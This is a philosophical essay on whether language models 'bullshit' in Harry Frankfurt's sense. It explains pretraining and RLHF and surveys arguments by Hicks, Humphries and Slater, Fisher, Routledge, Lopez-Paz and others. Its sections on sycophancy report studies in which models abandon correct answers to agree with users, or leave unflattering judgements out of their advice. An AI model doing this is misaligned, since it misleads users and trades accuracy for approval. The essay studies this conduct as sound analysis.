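# Frankfurt's concept of bullshit and language models' indifference to truth

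## What Frankfurt meant by bullshit, and how chatbots learn to answer

Bullshit, as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word in *On Bullshit* (2005), is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Liars do care, since they need a view of what the truth is before they can try to hide it. Since 2022 philosophers and computer scientists have argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, bullshit in this sense, and since 2025 some have tried to measure how much. Much of the argument is about why chatbots often tell users what they want to hear. It isn't obvious whether this happens because truth plays no part in what the models say or because something else outweighs it.

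Frankfurt first published *On Bullshit* as an essay in 1986. It became a surprise best-seller as a book nearly twenty years later, and philosophers still disagree about how it defines bullshit. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, thinks that even a careful reader can't fit everything in it into one account. That is probably right, and the parts that don't fit together matter for chatbots.

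### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt defines bullshit by contrast with lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying is universally accepted, but the traditional one is that to lie is to make a statement to another person, believing it false and intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false and wants to mislead them, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true.

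People can also deceive while saying only what they believe. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She had a date with him last night, but she replies, truthfully, that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Philosophers call misleading people with true statements "paltering", and the traditional definition of lying does not include it.

Frankfurt is interested in how closely liars have to attend to the truth. They must think they know it, or they would have nothing to hide, and the falsehood they insert at one point in someone's beliefs has to fit the facts around it. Someone who bullshits doesn't have this constraint and can invent the surrounding details too. Frankfurt quotes an Eric Ambler novel in which a father advises his small son never to lie when he could bullshit his way through, and guesses that the father simply enjoyed the extra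 room for improvisation.

The essay's main example is a story about Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After having her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a run-over dog, and he replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt suspects that it may not have happened quite this way, but he takes the story at face value and asks what Wittgenstein is objecting to. On Frankfurt's reading, Pascal's fault is "that she is not even trying" to get something right. She was not lying, because she did feel awful, and she had not made even a careless mistake, because a mistake is a failed attempt to get something right. Frankfurt takes this indifference to how things are to be the essence of bullshit.

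Bullshitters can work very hard, so "not trying" here means not trying to get the facts right. Frankfurt's clearest cases come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to choose every word for its effect. Reitsma gives an example in which three colleagues make a television commercial suggesting that a weight-loss pill is safe and effective, which nobody has shown. Two of them know that the commercial misleads. The third, Edwina, has tuned every image for sales and has never asked herself whether the pill works. She best fits Frankfurt's description of indifference.

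Robison-Greene (2025), in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0*, compares truth to an archery target that truth-tellers try to hit and liars try to miss, while bullshitters spin round and shoot anywhere. The comparison explains how a bullshitter can hit the truth by accident, but it wrongly implies that bullshit is random. Frankfurt says explicitly that bullshit need not be impulsive, and Edwina aims carefully at a target other than truth.

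Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy of the real thing but is still a fake because of how it was made. So checking a statement against the facts cannot settle whether it was bullshit. The New Republic's *On Bullshit*, an article on Frankfurt's account, says that the speaker would have said the same thing had the statement been false. Nobody can rerun a politician's speech with the facts changed, but an experimenter can do something fairly close to that with a chatbot.

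### Two conditions that come apart

Frankfurt's account contains two conditions, though he does not always present them together. The negative condition, which Pascal's story illustrates, is a lack of concern with the truth. The positive condition comes later, when Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's one indispensable mark is that "he misrepresents what he is up to". Bullshitters conceal how little they care whether what they say is true, whereas liars conceal that they are leading the listener away from the truth.

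Some of the examples meet both conditions. Frankfurt imagines a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings, and the speech works only if they think it is sincere. He isn't trying to give them false beliefs about American history and doesn't really care what they think about it.

Pascal's remark meets only the negative condition. She was ill and speaking colourfully, and she probably wasn't trying to mislead Wittgenstein about what she was doing. Advertising is harder to classify. Viewers know that a commercial exists to sell something, so the advertiser has little to hide about that purpose, but a commercial like Edwina's does depend on people taking its hints as information.

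It would be tidy to drop the positive condition at this point, but it does some work in the essay. Frankfurt discusses the "bull session", a conversation in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound. The participants don't hold themselves to the truth, and yet Frankfurt says that this is not bullshit, because nobody pretends otherwise. Without the positive condition, bull sessions become bullshit; with it, Pascal's remark stops being an example. He never settles the matter. Philosophers writing about ChatGPT have dealt with it by splitting the concept into soft bullshit, which is indifferent to truth but involves no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing, and hard bullshit, which adds that intention. (G. A. Cohen used the word for something else again, text so unclear that nobody could clarify it.)

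Frankfurt is also imprecise, though this is less often noticed, about how complete the indifference has to be. In one passage he says the truth of what bullshitters say is "of no central interest" to them, which leaves room for a little interest. A few pages later he says they pay no attention to it at all. He also allows that bullshitters pay attention to the facts when the facts affect their chances of getting away with it. For example, a politician might check a figure only because journalists will check it too, and would stop checking if they didn't. The truth influences what this politician says, but the politician doesn't care about it for its own sake.

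Frankfurt thinks bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying because of the habits it forms. Truth-tellers and liars both have to keep track of what is true, so lying exercises an ability that honest speech needs. People who bullshit a great deal say whatever suits them without checking whether it is true, and in time they may lose the habit of checking. Frankfurt offers no evidence for this, and it seems possible that practised liars also lose track of the truth. But his argument is a reason to examine how chatbots are trained, since any habits they have come from training.

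### How a chatbot learns to answer

Developers begin with a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. They also collect an enormous quantity of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that this token becomes more probable. Formally, it reduces the average of

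−log p(next token | preceding text)

across the whole collection. This penalty is close to zero when the network gave the actual next token a probability close to one, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Researchers call this stage pretraining, and they call the result a base model. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". Training makes whichever word comes next on the page more probable, whether that is "Canberra" or, because the page's author was confused, "Sydney". The penalty used in training does not depend on whether the word is true. But people write "Canberra" there much more often than "Sydney", and a network has to pick up a great many facts to predict well across billions of pages. Philosophers disagree about how much this shows about whether language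 models are indifferent to truth.

A base model continues text, so given a question, it may well produce five more, as if it were completing an exam paper. To get it to answer instead, developers next train it on example conversations with good replies, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to give each answer a score r. In the usual set-up the scores predict the choices by the formula

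P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, omits the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

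The score reflects what raters liked. Accurate answers often score higher because raters who know the subject will mark down false ones, but raters who don't know it, or who share the user's mistake, may not notice the error. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, cite earlier work in which both people and reward models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user.

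Developers also train chatbots on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. Training favours the answers that pass, and no rater has to approve them. But no such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, like whether their essay is any good or whether they should apologise to their sister. Researchers call all training after pretraining "post-training". heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about an international scientific assessment, describes post-training as an increasingly important source of improvement in AI systems.

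### Hallucination and sycophancy

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model makes confidently. In 2023 a lawyer prepared a court brief with ChatGPT and then discovered that most of the cases it cited did not exist. Frankfurt remarked that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about, and a chatbot that gets questions on every subject is often in roughly that position. But a hallucination needn't please anyone, and the model may contain no correct answer for the invented one to depart from.

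Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, test for it with simple sentences such as "I think the answer is B". A model that correctly picks C when given the question alone may pick B when that sentence comes before the question. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term "regressive sycophancy" for a change from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure from the user.

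Recent models are still sycophantic, though to very different degrees. Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic's Claude 5 family, and found that a user's mistaken claim could make them abandon answers they otherwise got right. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. Both figures measure more than sycophancy, because in half of the questions the model was wrong at first and the user supplied the correct answer.

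A subtler version appears when models give advice. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports on seven models and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It found that models that judged the poster to be in the wrong when asked independently often left that judgement out of their reply to the poster. A model can avoid displeasing the user in this way without asserting anything false.

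RLHF is the obvious cause because it trains directly on approval, but it can't be the only one. Yao and colleagues tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model shifted towards a claim in its prompt, before any rater had scored its answers. Base models largely didn't drop an answer when the user objected in conversation, but every post-trained version did.

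A model that answers a neutral question correctly but gives a wrong answer when the user expresses a view may lack concern for truth, or something may outweigh that concern. Concern for truth here means a disposition to let what one takes to be true affect what one says, which a model could have without having feelings. Frankfurt wrote that for most people the falsity of a statement is a reason not to make it, "however weak and easily overridden", and that for the bullshitter it is no reason at all. If the concern is absent, what the model takes to be true has no influence of its own on its answers, and the neutral answer was right only because nothing favored a wrong one. If the concern is outweighed, what the model takes to be true does influence its answers, but the user's approval influences them more. Shapira and colleagues add that the model may be treating the user's claim as evidence,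 in which case the wrong answer could be what it now takes to be true. A single wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but they differ in what should happen when the model is surer of its answer or when the user's approval is no longer at stake.

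## The argument that a text predictor is indifferent to truth

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people were calling it a bullshitter within days. In *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) called it "the greatest bullshitter ever" by Frankfurt's standard, because developers train language models to produce plausible text and OpenAI had acknowledged that the training contained no source of truth. They also noted that models seemed to pick up some ability to tell true from false as a by-product of learning to sound convincing, which complicates the claim in their title. When researchers asked one model to judge its own proposed answers, it did far better than chance.

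Four months later, the biologists Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023) objected to the word "hallucination" in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* because the word suggests that something has gone wrong. They argued that if ChatGPT puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion, it is doing what its designers built it to do, giving a plausible reply and guessing when the training data run out. They acknowledged that bullshitting seems to require an intention to impress people, which a program may not have, but suggested that the designers could have that intention.

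### An argument from what ChatGPT is for

The version of the argument that philosophers now debate comes from *ChatGPT is bullshit*, published in 2024 by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. They call it hard if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft otherwise. The general category is useful when a listener can tell that a speaker doesn't care about the truth but can't tell what else the speaker intends. Frankfurt's positive condition is required only for hard bullshit, and Fania Pascal's remark about the run-over dog counts as soft.

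The three philosophers are sure that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and they argue for this by cases. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't. If it has none, then it doesn't intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they must reflect what its makers built it to do, which is to continue a piece of text in a likely, human-sounding way. That is an aim at being convincing, which is different from an aim at being accurate. Either way it does not intend to convey truths. (Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions, and they are more tentative about that.)

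Rocks have no intentions either, and "ChatGPT is bullshit" agrees that it would be absurd to call them bullshitters. But the paper distinguishes ChatGPT from rocks, which don't produce sentences, and from books, which may contain bullshit but only carry what their authors wrote. ChatGPT composes new text that people can understand, the text looks like a series of assertions, and ChatGPT's makers designed it to write convincingly. The paper places ChatGPT somewhere between a pen, which writes nothing unless someone directs it, and a person who bullshits on their own initiative.

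This is a fair reply, but it changes the argument. The first case was supposed to be trivial, because a system without intentions is indifferent to truth and therefore produces soft bullshit. On this reply, a lack of intentions isn't enough, and ChatGPT differs from the rock because of what it is for. So both cases depend on the same substantial claim, that the system's function is to convince people rather than to inform them.

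Some of the evidence offered for this claim comes from ChatGPT's failures at the time. Researchers who asked it to support its statements about biology got five references to papers that didn't exist, with identification numbers that belonged to unrelated articles. Other researchers found that a model asked to justify a false claim rarely checked itself and tended to add more false claims. One would expect such failures from a system indifferent to truth, but also from one that lacks the information and has learned always to give an answer, much as a student who wants to be right may still guess in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

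### Why they reject "lie" and "hallucination"

Lying requires contradicting one's own beliefs, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs that it means to share. They reject "hallucination" because it means faulty perception, and language models don't perceive anything. They also reject "confabulation", a psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with invented material, because it suggests that invention happens only when the answer is false. ChatGPT produces true and false answers in the same way, by predicting the next token. They therefore accept, in a popular version of the argument for Scientific American (*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*), that it is "bullshitting even when it says true things".

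The choice of word has practical effects too. Someone who thinks a chatbot is hallucinating will try to improve what it "sees", perhaps by connecting it to reliable sources. The three philosophers thought such attempts had mostly failed. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, think "bullshit" is no improvement, because all three words borrow from human psychology and none helps explain why chatbots get facts wrong.

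A language model produces true and false answers by the same process. This is a reason not to call the false ones "hallucinations", if that word implies a special malfunction, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are bullshit. That depends on whether the process responds to the truth. A careful person adding up a long bill uses the same method whether they get the total right or wrong, and nobody would say that they don't care what the total is.

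### From predicting text to indifference

Training a model to predict text does not by itself imply that the model is indifferent to truth, because selecting for one thing can produce a system that tracks something else. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that closely track where predators are and people who care whether what they say is true. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that people first wanted true beliefs because such beliefs are useful for almost any purpose, and came to be concerned with truth as a result. If Nozick is right, a process that was never aimed at a concern for truth can still produce one.

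Knowledge of what is true can also help a network predict text. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept this up to a point. If people write true sentences more often than false ones, true continuations will tend to be more likely, and a good predictor will be right more often than chance. They reply that human bullshitters are also right more often than chance, since some truth is part of what makes bullshit convincing.

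This defence works because being accurate isn't the same as caring about accuracy. But it also means that proponents of the indifference argument can't use ChatGPT's errors as direct evidence of indifference, any more than their critics can use its successes as direct evidence of concern. The question is then why ChatGPT gives true answers when it does.

A small calculation shows what pretraining does and doesn't encourage. Suppose that, of the pages that complete a certain sentence, 70% repeat a popular mistake and 30% state the fact. If the network gives the mistake a probability p and the fact the rest, its average penalty is

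−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is exactly 0.7. At that point the penalty is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A network that reversed the two probabilities, giving the fact 70%, would have a penalty of about 0.95. It would do worse in training for favouring the truth, even if it had worked out from thousands of other pages which answer was correct.

However, the network's prediction also depends on the text before the sentence. If that text reads like an encyclopedia, the fact may be a much likelier continuation than the mistake, but the mistake may be likelier if the text reads like a forum post by somebody confused. Information about what is true and what sort of writer is at work helps the network predict both well. Pretraining therefore favors learning what is true and using it only when a truthful writer would. The previous section's politician, who checks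 a figure only because journalists will check it too, is in a similar position. Neither is a bullshitter on the stricter of Frankfurt's two descriptions, in which bullshitters pay no attention to the truth at all, but both might be on the looser one, in which the truth is of no central interest to them.

The 2024 paper's account of training also leaves out what follows next-word prediction. Developers go on to train chatbots on raters' preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. If a system's purpose depends on what its makers selected it for, it also depends on these later stages, some of which select for correct answers.

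### Likely text and true text

Lopez-Paz, a machine-learning researcher at Meta, has made the most thorough recent case that likelihood and truth are different things. Likelihood isn't necessary for truth, because unlikely things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery or learning they have a rare disease. It isn't sufficient either, because a lie repeated a million times in the training text becomes very probable but remains false. If the training text were full of the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", a model that answered "Berlin" would be doing its training task correctly.

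The training penalty can even get worse while the answers get better. In an example using probabilities from Lopez-Paz, two models answer the same two questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 on both questions, so it gets both wrong, and its average penalty is about 0.71. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on the first question and 0.01 on the second. It gets one question right, but its average penalty is about 2.64 because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large.

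What marks out a truth, on his view, is invariance, meaning that it stays the same across different ways of getting at it. People are right to believe that Paris is the capital of France because newspapers, teachers, encyclopedias and friends all agree. If the biggest source contradicted all the others, they would suspect an error or propaganda. He illustrates the difference between this and ordinary prediction with three linked quantities:

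X₁ = noise of size e

Y = X₁ + more noise of size e

X₂ = Y + noise of size 1

Here X₁ helps to cause Y, and Y helps to cause X₂. The best rule for predicting Y from X₁ alone is to multiply X₁ by 1, whatever the value of e. A rule that uses both X₁ and X₂ predicts more accurately, but its best multipliers depend on e. They are 1/(e² + 1) for X₁ and e²/(e² + 1) for X₂, which gives 0.5 and 0.5 when e is 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 when e is 3. The more accurate rule, fitted in one setting, will therefore be wrong in a setting with a different e, while the rule that uses only X₁ works in every setting. Written text is arguably more like X₂ than X₁. People write things partly because they are true and partly for other reasons, and the mixture varies from place to place.

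Lopez-Paz sketches how a chatbot might look for invariant answers. The model would list perspectives that could change the answer to a question, respond from each one, and keep only what the responses have in common. For a set of symptoms, it might respond as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the responses have nothing in common, the model should abstain. He offers no experimental evidence that this works, and he acknowledges obstacles. Earlier attempts to train systems for invariance produced little evidence that they beat ordinary training. The perspectives of a single model are also not independent sources, because an error found throughout its training text can appear in all of them.

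The main counterargument he considers is the "scaling hypothesis", that a model trained on enough data would encounter every correlation in every setting and would need no separate principle of invariance. He replies that new settings keep arising. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the problem shrinks as the data grow, which matters a good deal in practice.

His argument supports one premise of the Glasgow argument, that pretraining does not aim at truth. It doesn't establish that the model is indifferent to truth, because it covers only the training objective and not what a network learns from being trained on it. But invariance does suggest a test. A user's opinion about the capital of Australia doesn't affect what the capital is, so a model fails if its answer changes with that opinion. A model that fails may have no concern for truth, or may have some but give more weight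 to approval. A model could also pass by giving everyone the same false answer.

### Whether checking is enough

Hicks, Humphries and Slater treat bullshit as a result of the system's nature, whereas the philosopher Sarah Fisher, in a 2024 reply, treats it as something a system can stop doing. She thinks that "indifferent" may be the wrong word for a machine without a mind, and that such a machine may not even say things, any more than the wind says "shh" when it blows through trees. She therefore proposes a separate notion for machines, mindless bullshitting. A system does this when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not assessed for truth.

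By this definition, a system that answers a factual question by plain next-word generation is bullshitting, even when the answer is true. A story written on request isn't bullshit, since the user didn't want facts. An answer also isn't bullshit if the system compared a draft with reference texts before showing it to the user, or passed the question to a search engine or calculator. This holds even if the check misses an error or the source is poor, just as someone who repeats an error from a bad newspaper is mistaken but not bullshitting.

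Fisher's example is a question about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. In October 2023 ChatGPT replied with five cheerful paragraphs about a garden party in the summer of 1992, a misstep at the water's edge and a soaked but smiling Major. A month later it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of this. It looked to Fisher as if ChatGPT had started checking its answers. That may be right, but two replies aren't enough to show it. They could differ by chance, because chatbots choose partly at random among likely continuations, or because OpenAI had trained the later version to express doubt about odd stories without adding any check on whether they were true.

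The definition also has trouble with sycophancy. Suppose a model assesses a user's claim as false but agrees with it anyway. Read literally, the definition does not count this as bullshitting, because the model has made an assessment. Fisher says elsewhere that she wants to know whether available information constrains the output. This is a better criterion because it depends on whether the assessment affected the answer. But information can constrain an answer a little or a lot, and a model that corrects small mistakes while going along with large ones would fall somewhere in between.

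### Motives, functions and compasses

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, thinks the whole charge is mistaken. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) points out that an actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song are indifferent to whether their words are true, yet neither is bullshitting. In his view, they and chatbots lack the ulterior motive that makes Frankfurt's bullshitter a threat to respect for truth. The actor and the singer do count against a definition that covers any utterance made with indifference to truth, but Fisher's restriction to requests for facts would exclude them without any mention of motives.

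Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, sets three requirements for bullshit, which are a disregard for truth, a failure to disclose that disregard, and an ulterior motive. She argues that ChatGPT meets all three, since OpenAI built it to keep users in the conversation and benefits when they stay. This motive is the company's, and whether it can make a program's output bullshit is part of the larger question about agency. Her argument is at least a reason not to assume that no motive is involved.

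In a longer paper published in October 2025, Routledge also uses philosophical theories of function to argue that the Glasgow critique has implausible implications. In the shorter article, he denies that the nature of the tool makes every chatbot output bullshit. He says a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but by doing so helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well a model tracks truth in this indirect way depends on its training data and fine-tuning.

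A compass only responds to magnetism, but its function is to show where north is. Similarly, the fact that a language model only predicts words doesn't show that its function has nothing to do with truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves compare the development of ChatGPT to artificial selection, and connect a thing's function with what it was selected for. If developers keep the versions that answer questions correctly and discard those that don't, they are selecting partly for accuracy. They may also select for answers that please people, so the function could easily be mixed.

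Routledge goes too far, though, when he concludes that it is misleading to call the model indifferent to truth. A compass tracks north without caring about it. If somebody puts a magnet next to it, the needle swings towards the magnet, and nothing in the compass resists the change. If a chatbot is like this, its answers should be reliable when the likely answer is also the true one. When it isn't, they should follow whatever else is likely, such as the opinion the user has just expressed. That is very close to absent concern. For the outweighed-concern hypothesis to be right, something in the model has to keep favouring the true answer even when it is being pulled towards another.

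### What has dated, and what a checker shows

Some of the 2024 paper's factual premises are now out of date. It described connecting chatbots to search engines, databases and mathematical software as a remedy that "doesn't work very well", and noted that even with such software, ChatGPT still regularly got mathematical questions wrong, especially multi-step ones. It expressed doubt that training models to reason step by step would completely solve the problem. It also quoted two other researchers' view that no reasoning is involved when language models get arithmetic right.

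That last view is now very hard to defend. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly that statement, and several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof.

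The paper's conceptual objection to tools has held up better. A model that consults a database still predicts likely text when it writes its query and summarizes the result, so the database may only make the answer more convincing. Fisher considered the same mathematical software in the same year and concluded that ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when it uses the software properly. The two papers agree about how the tool works but disagree about whether the check has to express some aim of the model's own or only has to take place.

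A proof checker illustrates this disagreement. The Lean community certified the proof on grounds unrelated to how anyone came up with it. A student who doesn't care about arithmetic can still hand in a page of correct sums if the teacher refuses every wrong one, and a system with no concern for truth could in principle do the same with Lean by submitting attempts until one passed. The checker guarantees the truth of what it accepts, regardless of what the system that wrote it is like.

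In practice, blind guessing would never have found this proof. Even a system that got each step right 99% of the time, but could not correct itself, would complete a thousand-step argument only about once in 23,000 attempts. A checker helps greatly by catching errors as they occur, but somebody or something still has to propose steps with a reasonable chance of being valid. So the proof is good evidence that a language model can respond to mathematical truth in great detail, and it counts heavily against the idea that such models only reproduce the form of what people write.

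Success with Lean is much weaker evidence about what a model does with this ability when no checker is present. With Lean, the valid step is also the one that succeeds, so a model that cared only about success would behave just like one that cared about truth. Results without such a guarantee don't settle the matter either. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-written mathematics manuscripts for errors less than a day after posting them in October 2026, but mathematicians who care about truth also publish mistakes. A more revealing case would be a user who proudly shows the model their own flawed proof and asks what it thinks. The model may be able to find the flaw, but agreeing that the proof works would please the user more, and no program will reject the answer if it is false.

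## Whether something without intentions can bullshit

When a chatbot praises a flawed proof, the praise may well be bullshit, but it is hard to say who the bullshitter is. The chatbot may have no intentions. Its makers have never seen the proof, and the user sincerely wanted to know whether it worked. Philosophers have blamed the model, the people who pass its text on and the company behind it. One could also blame the public, whose writing and preferences shaped the model.

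### The case against the model

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are sure only that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They argue more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit, because it may have something close enough to an intention to mislead people about its agenda.

One argument builds on a comparison Hicks and his co-authors make between ChatGPT's development and artificial selection, which gives the program a function. Philosophers who want to explain minds in scientific terms have long used functions of this kind to account for what thoughts and desires are about. If a function can amount to an intention, ChatGPT intends to come across as an ordinary conversation partner with beliefs and aims. Hicks and his co-authors doubt that it has beliefs or aims, so on this argument it misleads people about what sort of thing they are talking to.

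The other reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who takes this stance predicts what a system will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, as people do when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. The method is useful when nobody understands a system's inner workings well enough to predict its behavior from them, as with ChatGPT. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that supposing ChatGPT wants to convey truths leads to bad predictions, and that supposing it is trying to pass for a person makes it easier to guess when it will say something false.

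But chatbots often announce that they are not people. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reproduces an all-purpose apology that ChatGPT gave in November 2023, which includes the words "As an AI language model, I strive to provide accurate and helpful information". The first half of that statement undermines any attempt to pass for a person. The second half is closer to what Frankfurt had in mind, because he thought bullshitters hide their indifference to truth. A system that claimed to strive for accuracy while being indifferent to it would fit that description well. The charge of hard bullshit therefore looks stronger if it is about accuracy than if it is about personhood, but it then depends entirely on whether the model really is indifferent to accuracy.

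The intentional stance is only as good as its predictions, and the supposed aim that predicts best varies with the task. Supposing that Claude wants a valid proof works quite well for predicting what it will do with a proof checker, but supposing that a sycophantic model wants to please the user works better for predicting what it will say about the user's poem. People have more than one aim too, so this is no reason to give up the stance, but it makes "hard bullshitter" doubtful as a description of everything a chatbot does.

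### The user, the designers and the public

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also consider whether the real bullshitter is the user, with ChatGPT as a "bullshit machine". A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT wants the marker to think an attentive person wrote it, but doesn't much care whether it is true, though it has to be on topic. Frankfurt held that repeated bullshit is still bullshit if whoever originated it was unconcerned with its truth. So it matters who originated the essay, and the three philosophers think ChatGPT has some claim to be the originator because it composes the text.

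This account works for the essay but not for the flawed proof, because the user there doesn't pass the answer on to anyone and is the person it misleads. The same is true of anyone who asks a chatbot about a symptom in good faith.

In Undark, Bergstrom and Ogbunu attribute the intention to the designers, on the condition that the designers built the algorithm to impress or persuade people without taking care to maximise truth or logical consistency. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it has an odd consequence. If two companies released identical programs, and the first had worked hard on accuracy while the second had not, only the second company's program would be bullshitting, even though both would give the same answers for the same internal reasons. It is also unclear how much care is enough. Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of fine-tuning, alongside fluent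 language and the avoidance of harm, so the designers of ChatGPT presumably take some care.

That leaves the public, who wrote the text that models learn from. Raters who prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance also help make a chatbot overconfident, but they may care a great deal about the truth and have missed an error. Everyone involved could want true answers and still produce a system that says whatever sounds good. If so, looking for a guilty person is the wrong approach, and the charge of bullshitting must either apply to the system itself or be dropped.

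### Whether indifference needs a mind

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, thinks that critics conclude too quickly that language models bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter has aims, which a model lacks, so a model's output may resemble bullshit without the model being a bullshitter. Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, agrees that the word presupposes an agent with a motive for ignoring the truth. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, starts from much the same premise but concludes that a chatbot is bullshitting when it names the capital of Canada, because "There's nothing there to do the caring".

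Tigard and Landes disagree about what indifference is. If it is an attitude, like boredom, only something with a mind can have it. If it is just the absence of caring, everything without a mind has it. Similarly, people call someone who can't see blind, but they don't call a stone blind, because a stone could never see. Tigard in effect treats chatbots like the stone, so they can't be indifferent, while Landes treats them like the blind person, so they can.

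Tigard's position is closer to the critics' than it sounds. According to Sariyar, Tigard thinks a model's output is marked more by fakery than by falsity, because it sounds like someone vouching for a claim but has no commitment behind it. This is much like Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit to a counterfeit. Sariyar prefers to describe chatbots by what they do in a conversation, which is to supply a plausible next contribution that the user can accept, revise or drop. That description fits a request for a tactful email, where truth hardly matters, much better than it fits a medical question. Sariyar also warns that people may start to accept text because it keeps things moving and stop asking what justifies it, which is roughly the danger the word "bullshit" was meant to point out.

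Landes's examples suggest a third way to understand indifference. Suppose a friend likes to pose as an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If you know this and he tells you that he slept three hours, you learn that he slept more than three. But if he has no idea how long he slept and just picks a low number, you learn nothing. In this sense, indifference means that the words don't depend on the facts. Something without a mind can be indifferent in the same way, as a stopped clock is when its reading no longer depends on the time.

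On this third understanding, though, a chatbot's lack of feelings does not show that it is indifferent to truth. Its answer about the capital of Canada carries a good deal of information about what the capital is. Whether a chatbot is indifferent becomes an empirical question, and its accuracy is evidence that it is not.

Concern for truth requires more than a link to the facts. An encyclopedia is linked to the facts because its authors were careful, but the encyclopedia itself has no beliefs about what is true.

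### Gunkel and Coghlan's objections

In *Cut the crap* (2025), David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan propose identifying bullshit by examining the text instead of the speaker. They agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but they would judge this by flaws in the text, such as exaggeration, bad logic or empty profundity. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt sets out their three reasons in *Output first*.

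They point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth. If so, calling these models wholly indifferent is misleading, and indifference can't explain why some of their output is bullshit. This is a good objection to the claim that models are totally indifferent, but they could still be partially indifferent, and Frankfurt's wording leaves room for a bullshitter with a little interest in the truth. A model could respond to the truth when asked about chemistry but hardly at all when asked whether the user's business plan is any good.

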